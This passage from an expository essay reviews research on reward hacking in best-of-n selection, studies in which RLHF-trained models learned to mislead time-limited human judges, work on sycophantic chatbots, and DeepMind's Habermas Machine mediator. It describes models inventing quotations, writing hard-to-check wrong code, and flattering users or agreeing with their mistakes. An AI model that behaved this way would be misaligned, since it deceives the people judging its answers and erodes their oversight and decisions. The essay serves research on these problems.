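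Jenner also suspected that filtering looks safe because people seldom filter very hard. LawrenceC said that RL regularly finds text that best-of-n would need about 10 trillion samples to find, and did not think a pick from that many samples would be clearly safe either. Rohin Shah expected extreme outputs to be a worse problem for filtering than for RL, because filtering can raise the score only by sampling more and more extreme answers, while RL can change how the model produces answers.

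Gao and colleagues' curves come closest to a test. RL moved much further from the original generator than best-of-n did, but the two methods gave broadly similar results at equal scores from the stand-in reward model. RL initially gained less real quality for the same score, then reached a higher peak. Davidad objected that these curves compare a reward model with people's clicks. The worry was about the gap between those clicks and what a group of researchers would conclude with unlimited time, which is the gap between approval and value. The curves don't show whether RL or filtering widens that gap more.

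### When more options make the pick worse

Khalaf and colleagues use the term "inference-time reward hacking" for cases where choosing among more answers raises the score but lowers true quality. They say that as the number of answers grows, quality can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. They also state that quality can change direction only once, which is too general. In the example with the rare quirk, the chosen answer's value falls to about 0.9 at 2,000 answers and recovers to about 1.5 at 10,000, because by then several answers have the quirk and the best of them is chosen.

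Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the decline for questions with a right answer. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the wrong ones. If correct answers score better on average, picking from two answers helps. With many answers, the averages matter less than the spread, because only the extreme scores compete. For normally distributed scores, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

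n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2 × (σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. This applies when correct answers have the higher mean and wrong ones the wider spread.

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, n* is about 23. With 1.2 in place of 1.4, it is about 270,000. Small differences in the spread of a reward model's scores for wrong answers can determine whether choosing among more answers is harmless. Yano and colleagues propose estimating n* from the scores alone, by fitting two overlapping normal distributions and treating the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. This lets a system stop sampling early without knowing which answers are right, but the method would fail if the reward model preferred wrong answers on average.

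Theorists also disagree about how good best-of-n can be. Huang and colleagues show in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that it can fall short of the best possible method when the reward model's average squared error is small but not zero, and that large n leads to reward hacking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one, and judge the reward model by how often it orders pairs wrongly. By these measures, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen, though too large an n still does harm. Their variant penalizes answers that the original generator is unlikely to write, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. A win rate matches how developers collect preferences, but it counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss.

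### Picking with less trust in the score

One way to hedge is soft best-of-n, which selects each answer with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is 0, the choice is random, and when λ is very large, the method is ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 answers to one prompt, after deliberately making the highest-scoring 5% misleading. With the best λ, true quality was about 10% higher than under best-of-n once there were around 50 answers to choose from. Finding that λ requires true quality scores for some of the answers, for example from a slower and better judge.

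Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is too unusual for the reward model to score reliably, so they subtract a penalty from its score. They tested this with a small Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at 512 answers.

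| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three tests. On the two that were unlike its training data, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score, so including the score made the selection worse. Choosing the most typical answer is reasonable for arithmetic, but for a metaphor about time, it would probably mean choosing the river again.

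The same problem occurs in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model propose up to 75 short movements at a time for a simulated robot. A second simulator, with deliberate errors, predicted the result of each movement and selected one. Over 60 task settings, going from 1 proposal to 75 raised the overall share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. But in one group of tasks, which the researchers picked out because the problem was severe there, going from 30 proposals to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70%.

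In one analysis, the researchers let the robot choose only among movements that the flawed simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 to 161 as the number of proposals increased from 5 to 75. A safety check can't remove these mistakes if it relies on the same predictions that caused them. Soft selection raised safe completion by about 4 points under two of the three kinds of simulator error and by about 1 point under the third.

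### Training a generator for the pick that follows

Nakano and colleagues proposed a different remedy for WebGPT, changing RL so that it improves the result after best-of-n. Ordinary RL doesn't account for that later choice, as in the earlier example of short and long replies.

Suppose every answer from generator A beats 80% of the original generator's answers. Half of generator B's answers beat 95% of the original generator's, and the other half beat only 20%. A single answer from A scores 0.80 on average and one from B scores 0.575, so ordinary training favors A. But four answers from B include at least one that beats 95% in 15 cases out of 16. Always picking the best of four answers therefore gives an average score of 0.90 with B and 0.80 with A.

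Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, turn this idea into a training method. They prove that the best generator for a given later selection step is the solution of an ordinary RLHF problem with a transformed reward. In their practical version, the developer first replaces each answer's reward with u, the share of the original generator's answers that it beats. For best-of-4, training then uses a reward of exp(10u). An answer that beats half gets 148, one that beats 90% gets 8,103, and one that beats them all gets 22,026. Moving from 90% to the top adds more reward than moving from the middle to 90%, so training focuses more on making excellent answers possible than on avoiding poor ones.

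Compared with the best existing methods, this improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and up to 8% for summaries. A negative version of the reward, which prepares a generator for attackers who try repeatedly and keep the worst output, raised the corresponding win rate for harmlessness by up to 5%. A larger reward model trained on the same kinds of comparisons judged the outputs. It agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so these are gains in predicted approval.

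Later work extends the approach. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) trains models to maximize the highest reward among several answers. It notes that improving the accuracy of single answers usually reduces variety, which lowers the chance that at least one of several is right. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) gives a framework that also covers other ways of using several samples, such as soft best-of-n and self-consistency.

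These methods address WebGPT's loss of variety, but they do less about the shared reward model, because *InfAlign* derives its training method by assuming that the later pick uses the same reward. They also make the later pick matter more. Someone who can't tell generator B's good answers from its bad ones gets 0.575 on average and would have done better with A.

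## Judging answers from models trained to win approval

WebGPT's win rates measured only approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used tasks with known right answers. They trained models to win approval, had people judge the models' answers, and then checked how often the people were right.

### Judges with three to ten minutes

The first task came from QuALITY, a reading test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and three to five people working without a time limit had established the right one. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. A judge who could see the passage and the argument then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The researchers hired 35 judges through the freelance site Upwork, all native English speakers and most of them teachers, writers,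 editors or college students.

In the second task, models wrote programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. The judges were ten students with Python experience, most of them studying computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem.

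Judges earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the judges, who in a pilot wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, higher than the 0.49 for true correctness and close to the 0.63 between one judge and another.

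| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three versions, but correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up being wrong more than half the time.

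The table also shows where the extra approval went. Judges make an error when they approve a wrong answer or reject a right one, so

change in right answers approved = (change in approval + change in correctness − change in errors) / 2

where each quantity is a share of all answers. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the share of programs that were both right and approved did not change, and the whole 14-point rise in approval went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, about 8 of the 9.4 points went to wrong answers. With the other reading reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved right ones fell by about 5.

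The judges were often confident in these mistakes. After RLHF, they more often said they were 100% sure of a wrong answer to a reading question. For programs, wrong verdicts increased mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that bugs are easy to miss.

### More convincing arguments and less readable programs

One reading question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Before RLHF, the model argued in general terms for the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. After RLHF, it supported the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, including an estimate that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. Even if it were real, it would concern the national economy, not publishers' income. The judge still wrote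 that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

Before RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or based on irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were generally more consistent, and their logical errors were harder to see.

In one programming example, both versions of the model got the problem wrong. The earlier version's program put its main check in a separate, clearly named function, where a judge could easily find the mistake. The later version's program used nested loops and conditions with no separate functions. The judge couldn't follow it, so they wrote several tests, and the program passed them all. But it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests for the problem, compared with 58.3% for the earlier program, whose mistake the judge had caught.

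### Why tired judges and hard questions don't explain the result

Judges put at least as much effort into the answers produced after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after RLHF. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF, an average of 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the version, 71% to 90% of judges made more errors after RLHF.

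The share of wrong answers that a judge accepts can rise for a harmless reason. Suppose that 30 of 100 wrong programs pass a judge's simple tests, so the judge accepts 30% of them. If training fixes 35 of the other 70, the judge now accepts 30 of the 65 wrong programs that remain, or 46%. The higher rate makes the judge seem worse, even though the number of wrong programs accepted hasn't changed.

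Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only questions that both models got wrong. On the 65 problems in the example, the judge would have accepted 46% of the wrong programs before training as well. The rise they measured more closely resembles a case where training changes 18 of the 70 failing programs just enough to pass the simple tests. The judge would then accept 48 of the 100 wrong programs, despite being exactly as careful as before.

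The researchers also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct, and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong answers misled judges far less than after training for approval. The questions came from the same set and the judges worked under the same conditions, which suggests that the difference came from what the training rewarded.

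As the WebGPT arithmetic suggested, a person who has the same blind spots as the training signal provides a weak check when choosing among a model's outputs. The check is weakest on the errors that training favored, because training has already removed many of the errors the person would catch. People in Wen and colleagues' study judged one answer at a time, so the study does not show how much a side-by-side comparison would help. A second program that gives a different result might reveal a bug, but only if the two programs don't share it.

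### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues present their training as a standard form of RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage.

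In most cases, then, the trained model could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, which left persuasiveness as the main thing to reward. Chandna and colleagues consider these serious bugs that developers would try to avoid in a real product.

They reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. With roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from about 49% to 72%.

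Chandna and colleagues attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their results don't support that. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must account for part of the difference. The missing text does explain why the model learned so little.

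Their rerun also had no human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be more convincing than before in the other 28% of cases, and accuracy figures don't measure that. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either. They found that about a third of its problem descriptions were cut off and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But rewarding programs for passing two easy tests was meant to imitate the judges, and even with full descriptions, that reward would still miss errors the tests don't catch.

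Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design, because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer they rate. They also said they had never instructed the models to deceive judges or rewarded them for doing so. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment as a study of raters who can't check, but the paper did not mention the shortened passages, and readers took it as evidence about RLHF in general.

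The results therefore apply best when raters can't see the evidence they need to judge an answer, as when someone votes on a summary of a report they haven't read. They apply less to training in which the reward can track the truth. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products that learned from users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how large the effect is when developers train on paid annotators' judgments.

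An earlier study avoids the disputed setup but has no human judges. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models on about 100,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Accuracy on a multiple-choice truthfulness test fell by an average of 25%. Most of the decline came when the models learned to imitate the answers people had chosen, before any reinforcement learning. The same training made the models better at recognizing morally wrong actions, so its effect depended on what the raters' choices favored. The models also became much more likely to agree with prejudiced statements, with agreement rising from less than 40% to more than 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that the comparisons had taught the models to agree with users.

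### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than the people did. When readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

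In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A 2025 preprint of the study reports that they rated its answers 9% higher in quality.

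Nobody knows who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified. In two further experiments, people imagined themselves in disputes where Reddit readers had judged the person in their position to be wrong. The sycophantic answers had the same effects there, and the effects were larger. A rater who rewards such an answer is rewarding one that made their own judgment worse, at least by the Reddit readers' standard.

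In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, unlabeled and in random order. They then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the about 33% expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

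The options clearly differ here, and a person's choice shows whether they want to feel understood or to hear objections. Nearly half of the participants did not want the sycophantic chatbot.

Feeling understood is also worth something, so preferring the sycophantic chatbot is not simply a mistake. But over a longer period, using it may have a drawback that people can't see when they choose. In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, those assigned to the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent about as much time with other people as before.

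More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four personas from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the fourth was a baseline with no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. In the human study, 200 participants discussed topics such as a four-day workweek with one of the personas and rated it from 1 to 5.

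| Persona | Still correct under pressure | Result in the user study |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | Rated lowest for respect and satisfaction |
| Baseline | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic personas |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from baseline |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from baseline |

Satisfaction averaged 3.76 for the accuracy-first persona and 4.41 for the baseline. People rated the model lower when it was less agreeable than usual, but no higher when it was more agreeable. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views about 72% to 80% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral. Naveed and Fain suggest that ordinary training may have made it so agreeable that further flattery does not raise its ratings.

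Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in policy debates, so their results don't show that people preferred wrong answers. Their instructions also changed the personas' tone, not only how much they agreed, so participants might have accepted the same disagreement from a warmer chatbot.

### When people don't notice the difference

People can only choose a more accurate chatbot if they can tell which one it is. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students who were new to machine learning fixed faulty programs with the help of two chatbots. When a student held a mistaken belief about the problem, one chatbot went along with it and the other corrected it. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and kept more of their misconceptions. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no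 difference.

The sample was small, and the students used each chatbot on a different program, so they never saw two answers to the same question. Even so, the finding contrasts with Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. People talking about their own lives can tell support from challenge, and many choose support, whereas novices with a technical problem may not notice that a chatbot is agreeing with a mistake. A developer who collected only these students' ratings would have no reason to prefer the chatbot that helped them more.

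### What might help a judge

More time should help with some questions, since people without a time limit established the right answers for the reading test. But those people did not see a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues kept the time limits fixed and did not compare more and less skilled judges, so their results don't show how many fewer errors judges would have made with more time or expertise. The programming judges made errors despite their experience with Python.

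Judges can also get help from other AI systems. Wen and colleagues list several methods, such as having a model criticize an answer, having two models debate it, breaking the task into smaller parts, or generating test cases. They did not try any of these, and they point out that most research on such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

Some aids would catch only particular kinds of error. Judges in earlier debate experiments had a tool that marked whether a quotation really appeared in the passage. Such a tool would expose invented quotations but not real ones that have nothing to do with the question.

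Wen and colleagues tested an automatic detector that examines a model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar detector to find faulty programs from a model they had deliberately trained to write them. It rated a faulty program as more suspect than a sound one about 99% of the time on that model, but did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary rewards. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may miss errors that a model has learned through selection for approval.

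Warnings about the source of advice may do little to reduce its influence. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the advice influenced participants who believed a person had written it about as much as those who believed an AI had. A neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce its influence either.

The chatbot that corrected Bo and colleagues' students comes closest to a successful aid. It improved their work even though most of them didn't notice what it was doing. But it had an unusual advantage, because a separate model had already used the solutions to identify each student's misconceptions. A chatbot without the solutions could correct only the mistakes it recognized on its own.

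An aid also loses some of its value if developers train on it. Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for writing programs that passed two easy tests, and its programs then also passed the judges' own easy tests, which were not used in training. Someone choosing among such programs would learn more from a different kind of test, such as one with very large numbers or long strings, which the judges in the pilot had avoided.

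## The Habermas Machine, where a group votes on statements chosen to win its vote

The Habermas Machine is an experimental AI mediator from Google DeepMind. It writes statements that a small group of people can all accept on political questions they disagree about, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Before the group votes on the statements, a model predicts the vote and discards the statements likely to lose.

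### From five opinions to one statement

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion on the question. A 70-billion-parameter generator based on DeepMind's language model Chinchilla then receives all the opinions and writes 16 draft statements.

A much smaller reward model, with 1.4 billion parameters, takes one person's opinion and one draft and estimates how much that person would agree with the draft. Doing this for every person and every draft gives five predicted rankings, one per person. The system counts these as votes in a simulated election, and the winning draft becomes one of the options. It then repeats the procedure to produce the others. According to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, the group normally sees four options, so these are chosen from 64 drafts.

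Participants rate and rank the options, and a real election picks a winner. Each person then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The generator receives the critiques, the opinions and the winning statement, and the system produces new options in the same way. Participants vote again, then choose between the two winners. One question takes about 15 minutes.

Both kinds of election use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins, and a further rule picks the winner if the group's preferences form a cycle. The method also makes the count fairer when some statements are near-duplicates, though it doesn't make the options more varied. Suppose the generator writes three slightly different versions of a compromise, and three of five people prefer every version to a rival statement. If people voted only for their favorite,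 each version might get one vote and the rival would win with two. Under the Schulze method, the rival loses to each version by three to two, so one of the versions wins.

### Where earlier people's choices enter

The researchers trained the generator on its own statements in three rounds. In each round, new participants rated the current version's statements. They then trained the next version on statements with an average quality rating above 5 out of 7, including top statements from earlier rounds. This is a small real example of the retraining loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyzed for image generators.

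The reward model learned from participants' rankings using the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike a standard reward model, it also receives each participant's written opinion, so it can predict that two group members will disagree about the same draft.

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) tested an earlier version of the system, which also generated 16 drafts but chose the one with the highest average predicted agreement. For questions that divided the group at the start, the table shows the share of statements that divided the group less than the question did, and the share of rounds in which every member at least somewhat agreed with the statement.

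| Version | Less divisive than the question | Everyone agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Prompted, with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Trained on highly rated statements | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Trained, then best of 16 | 65.6% | 40.8% |

Choosing among 16 drafts raised the rate of unanimous agreement by about 9 points, but training the generator did not raise it. Later tests of the full Habermas Machine were consistent with this. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' high endorsement.

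The rule for combining the predictions mattered less. Bakker and colleagues compared choosing the highest average score with two alternatives, one that used only the least satisfied member's score and one that multiplied the members' scores. None of the three rules beat the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. The researchers suggest that maximizing the average already helped the least satisfied member. The same result would appear if the 16 drafts were so similar that the choice of rule made little difference.

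### How much the live vote can correct

If the reward model predicted every ranking perfectly, the first vote would only confirm the order it had already predicted for the four statements. Its predictions are better than chance but far from accurate enough to replace asking people. The LessWrong explainer describes a comparison in which the trained reward model predicted both individual rankings and group results significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that had received only instructions. This shows that training on people's rankings helped, but it doesn't establish that simulated winners usually match real ones.

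In the 2022 work, a second round of data improved the reward model's accuracy by only about 1%. The researchers excluded a third of the participants from the training data because these people rated the same statement too differently when they saw it twice. From the rest, they used only pairs of statements whose ratings differed by more than one point on a seven-point scale. The model therefore learned from clear preferences, whereas the options that survive a simulated election are likely to be close.

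A simple calculation shows what a live vote could add. Suppose the group acts as a single judge, whose approval of a draft is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, each with variance 1. The reward model predicts the first part perfectly but can't predict the second at all, which might be a reaction to one phrase.

| Selection | Gain in the predictable part | Gain in the unpredictable part |
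|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the best of 16 drafts | 1.77 | 0 |
| Then the reward model picks from four such winners | 0.58 | 0 |
| Or the group picks from the four | 0.27 | 0.90 |

The group's vote raises approval about twice as much as another choice by the reward model would. Roughly three-quarters of the group's gain comes from reactions the model failed to predict, because the simulated elections have already removed much of the variation it could predict.

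All these gains grow or shrink in proportion to how much the drafts differ. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the system had no special mechanism for producing diverse drafts and only prevented exact duplicates. They would prefer drafts that try different compromises and together reflect the range of opinions in the group. According to *Habermolt* (2026), a related method from *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish and colleagues, selects a set of statements that proportionally represents people's written opinions, instead of a single consensus.

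### A vote between almost identical revisions

In one published session, the vote had little at stake. The group discussed whether voting should be compulsory, and the researchers changed the usual procedure so that each of the four options came from a different version of the system. Two versions used the trained generator and two used the original language model. Only one version in each pair held a simulated election.

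The full system won the first vote. Its statement leaned against compulsory voting but also proposed that the government invest in other ways to raise turnout. None of the participants had suggested this, so this time the generator had given the group a new idea to accept or reject.

After the critiques, all the revised statements were close to that first winner and differed only in minor details. The statement from the trained generator without a simulated election won the second vote. One participant, who still disagreed with the majority, had stopped taking part. The session shows that a formal vote among four statements can offer almost no choice. Because the options were so similar, the result is very little evidence about which version is better, and the broader tests favored the simulated election.

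### What a critique can add to a ranking

Four statements can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking contains at most log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information. It also lets people express only their preferences among the statements on offer.

Ranking the four drafts can't reveal a condition that none of them mentions, but a critique can state it in one sentence. For example, someone might accept compulsory voting if people who can't afford the fine were exempt. If no draft mentions an exemption, this person might rank the drafts in the same order as someone who rejects compulsory voting altogether.

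The system then adds the critique to the generator's prompt, which changes the statements it is likely to write, whereas a ranking only helps it choose among statements it already writes. The reward model also receives the critique, so it can favor drafts that respond to it. Editing a chosen answer, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 3, similarly lets people change the text instead of only choosing among outputs.

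In the three main groups of experiments, participants preferred the winning revised statement to the winning initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because it came later, after they had put in more effort. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then vote on revised statements, some from a system that had received the critiques and some from one that had not. People ranked the statements informed by critiques higher, even after the researchers accounted for length.

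The benefit depends on how well people can put their views into words. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who struggle to explain themselves or who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the model's predictions, and asking them a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain.

### Comparison with human mediators

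To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. There was no critique stage. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105. Participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but not better at summarizing opinions fairly or including the minority. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while mediators took several minutes.

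The system's modest win over amateur mediators does not show how it would do against experienced ones. The system could also discard 15 drafts for each one it showed, a selection step the amateurs lacked.

### Whether groups moved closer together

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the shares of members on each side of a question. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60 points. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one of the three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

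Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this change. Another 372 people rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement did not increase. In an exploratory analysis, views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so having a mediator draft a joint statement may matter more than whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

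In surveys after each question, participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion 30% of the time and not changing their view 60% of the time. In two-thirds of cases, they said the final statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. Some participants may therefore have approved of the final statement because the process had changed their minds.

### Tests for bias toward the majority

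Members disagreed at the start of 77% of rounds. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority grew in 20% to 26%, so groups moved toward the majority more often than away from it.

To test whether the statements favored the majority, the researchers used an embedding model to place every opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree," then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in each statement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, which suggests that dissenters used their critiques to gain more influence than their numbers alone would have given them.

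Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements were not significantly more likely to move toward the majority. But the measure is rough and could easily miss a small bias or a persuasive choice of words. An opinion's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, in three weekly online sessions. Group agreement rose again. All groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between these shifts and the statements' leanings. The sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that a citizens' assembly normally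 includes.

### Endorsement, truth and understanding

A statement that everyone endorses can still be false. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. If all five members share a mistaken belief, a statement that repeats it may do well in both the simulated election and the real one. Critiques will expose the error only if at least one person recognizes it.

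Other critics object that even a true statement that everyone supported would not show that the members understood one another. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust each other. Everyone may accept a statement's wording while the underlying tension remains, which Sætra calls "the illusion of consensus." People who regard a machine as neutral may also examine its wording less critically.

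Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system treats people's preferences as given and maximizes support for a statement. In deliberation, people are supposed to defend their views, hear objections and perhaps change what they want, but with the machine they write and vote alone. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call this "deliberation without citizens." In their view, participants' positions change because an algorithm has calculated what they will find acceptable, not because another member has persuaded them.

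The system's name is also in dispute. Palomo Hernández says that Habermas thought genuine discussion requires openness to agreement but need not end in agreement. Habermas publicly distanced himself from the project in April 2025 and said the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about a report in the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung.

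Tessler, Evans and colleagues reply to some of this in a January 2026 paper. They grant that the original design put fair aggregation ahead of the quality of information, and they propose adding expert evidence, AI help with research, or a way for participants to challenge factual claims. They also accept that private, digital mediation may lose the trust and empathy people build face to face, though participants face less social pressure. They consider it an open empirical question whether personal contact is necessary for good proposals, or for people to stand by them later.

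The paper also defines common ground as something people accept for the purposes of a discussion, not necessarily something they deeply believe. A statement could describe agreement on one point and disagreement on another, and it would be a proposal for further debate, not a binding decision. This answers the charge that such a system must force a consensus. But the system in the experiments selected statements for predicted agreement, so it would produce an honest account of a disagreement only if that account was expected to win. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, though this is weaker evidence than a test of whether they could explain those viewpoints accurately.

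Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) released a version of the reply in August 2025, before Palomo Hernández's main critique appeared. The 2026 text addresses Sætra's objections more directly than the later ones.

### Larger groups and AI representatives

DeepMind tested the machine only on small groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues expect that optimizing for endorsement in a much larger group could produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then repeating the process with groups of tables. This would make the result easier to check, but it would also select for agreement several times. If 5% of people hold a view and people are assigned to tables at random, about 60% of the tables will have nobody who holds it. Most of the others will have only one person who does, and the view would still have to be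 kept at every later stage.

Some later work applies similar methods elsewhere. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite early, promising evidence from Supernotes, which combines notes that users of the social network X write to correct misleading posts.

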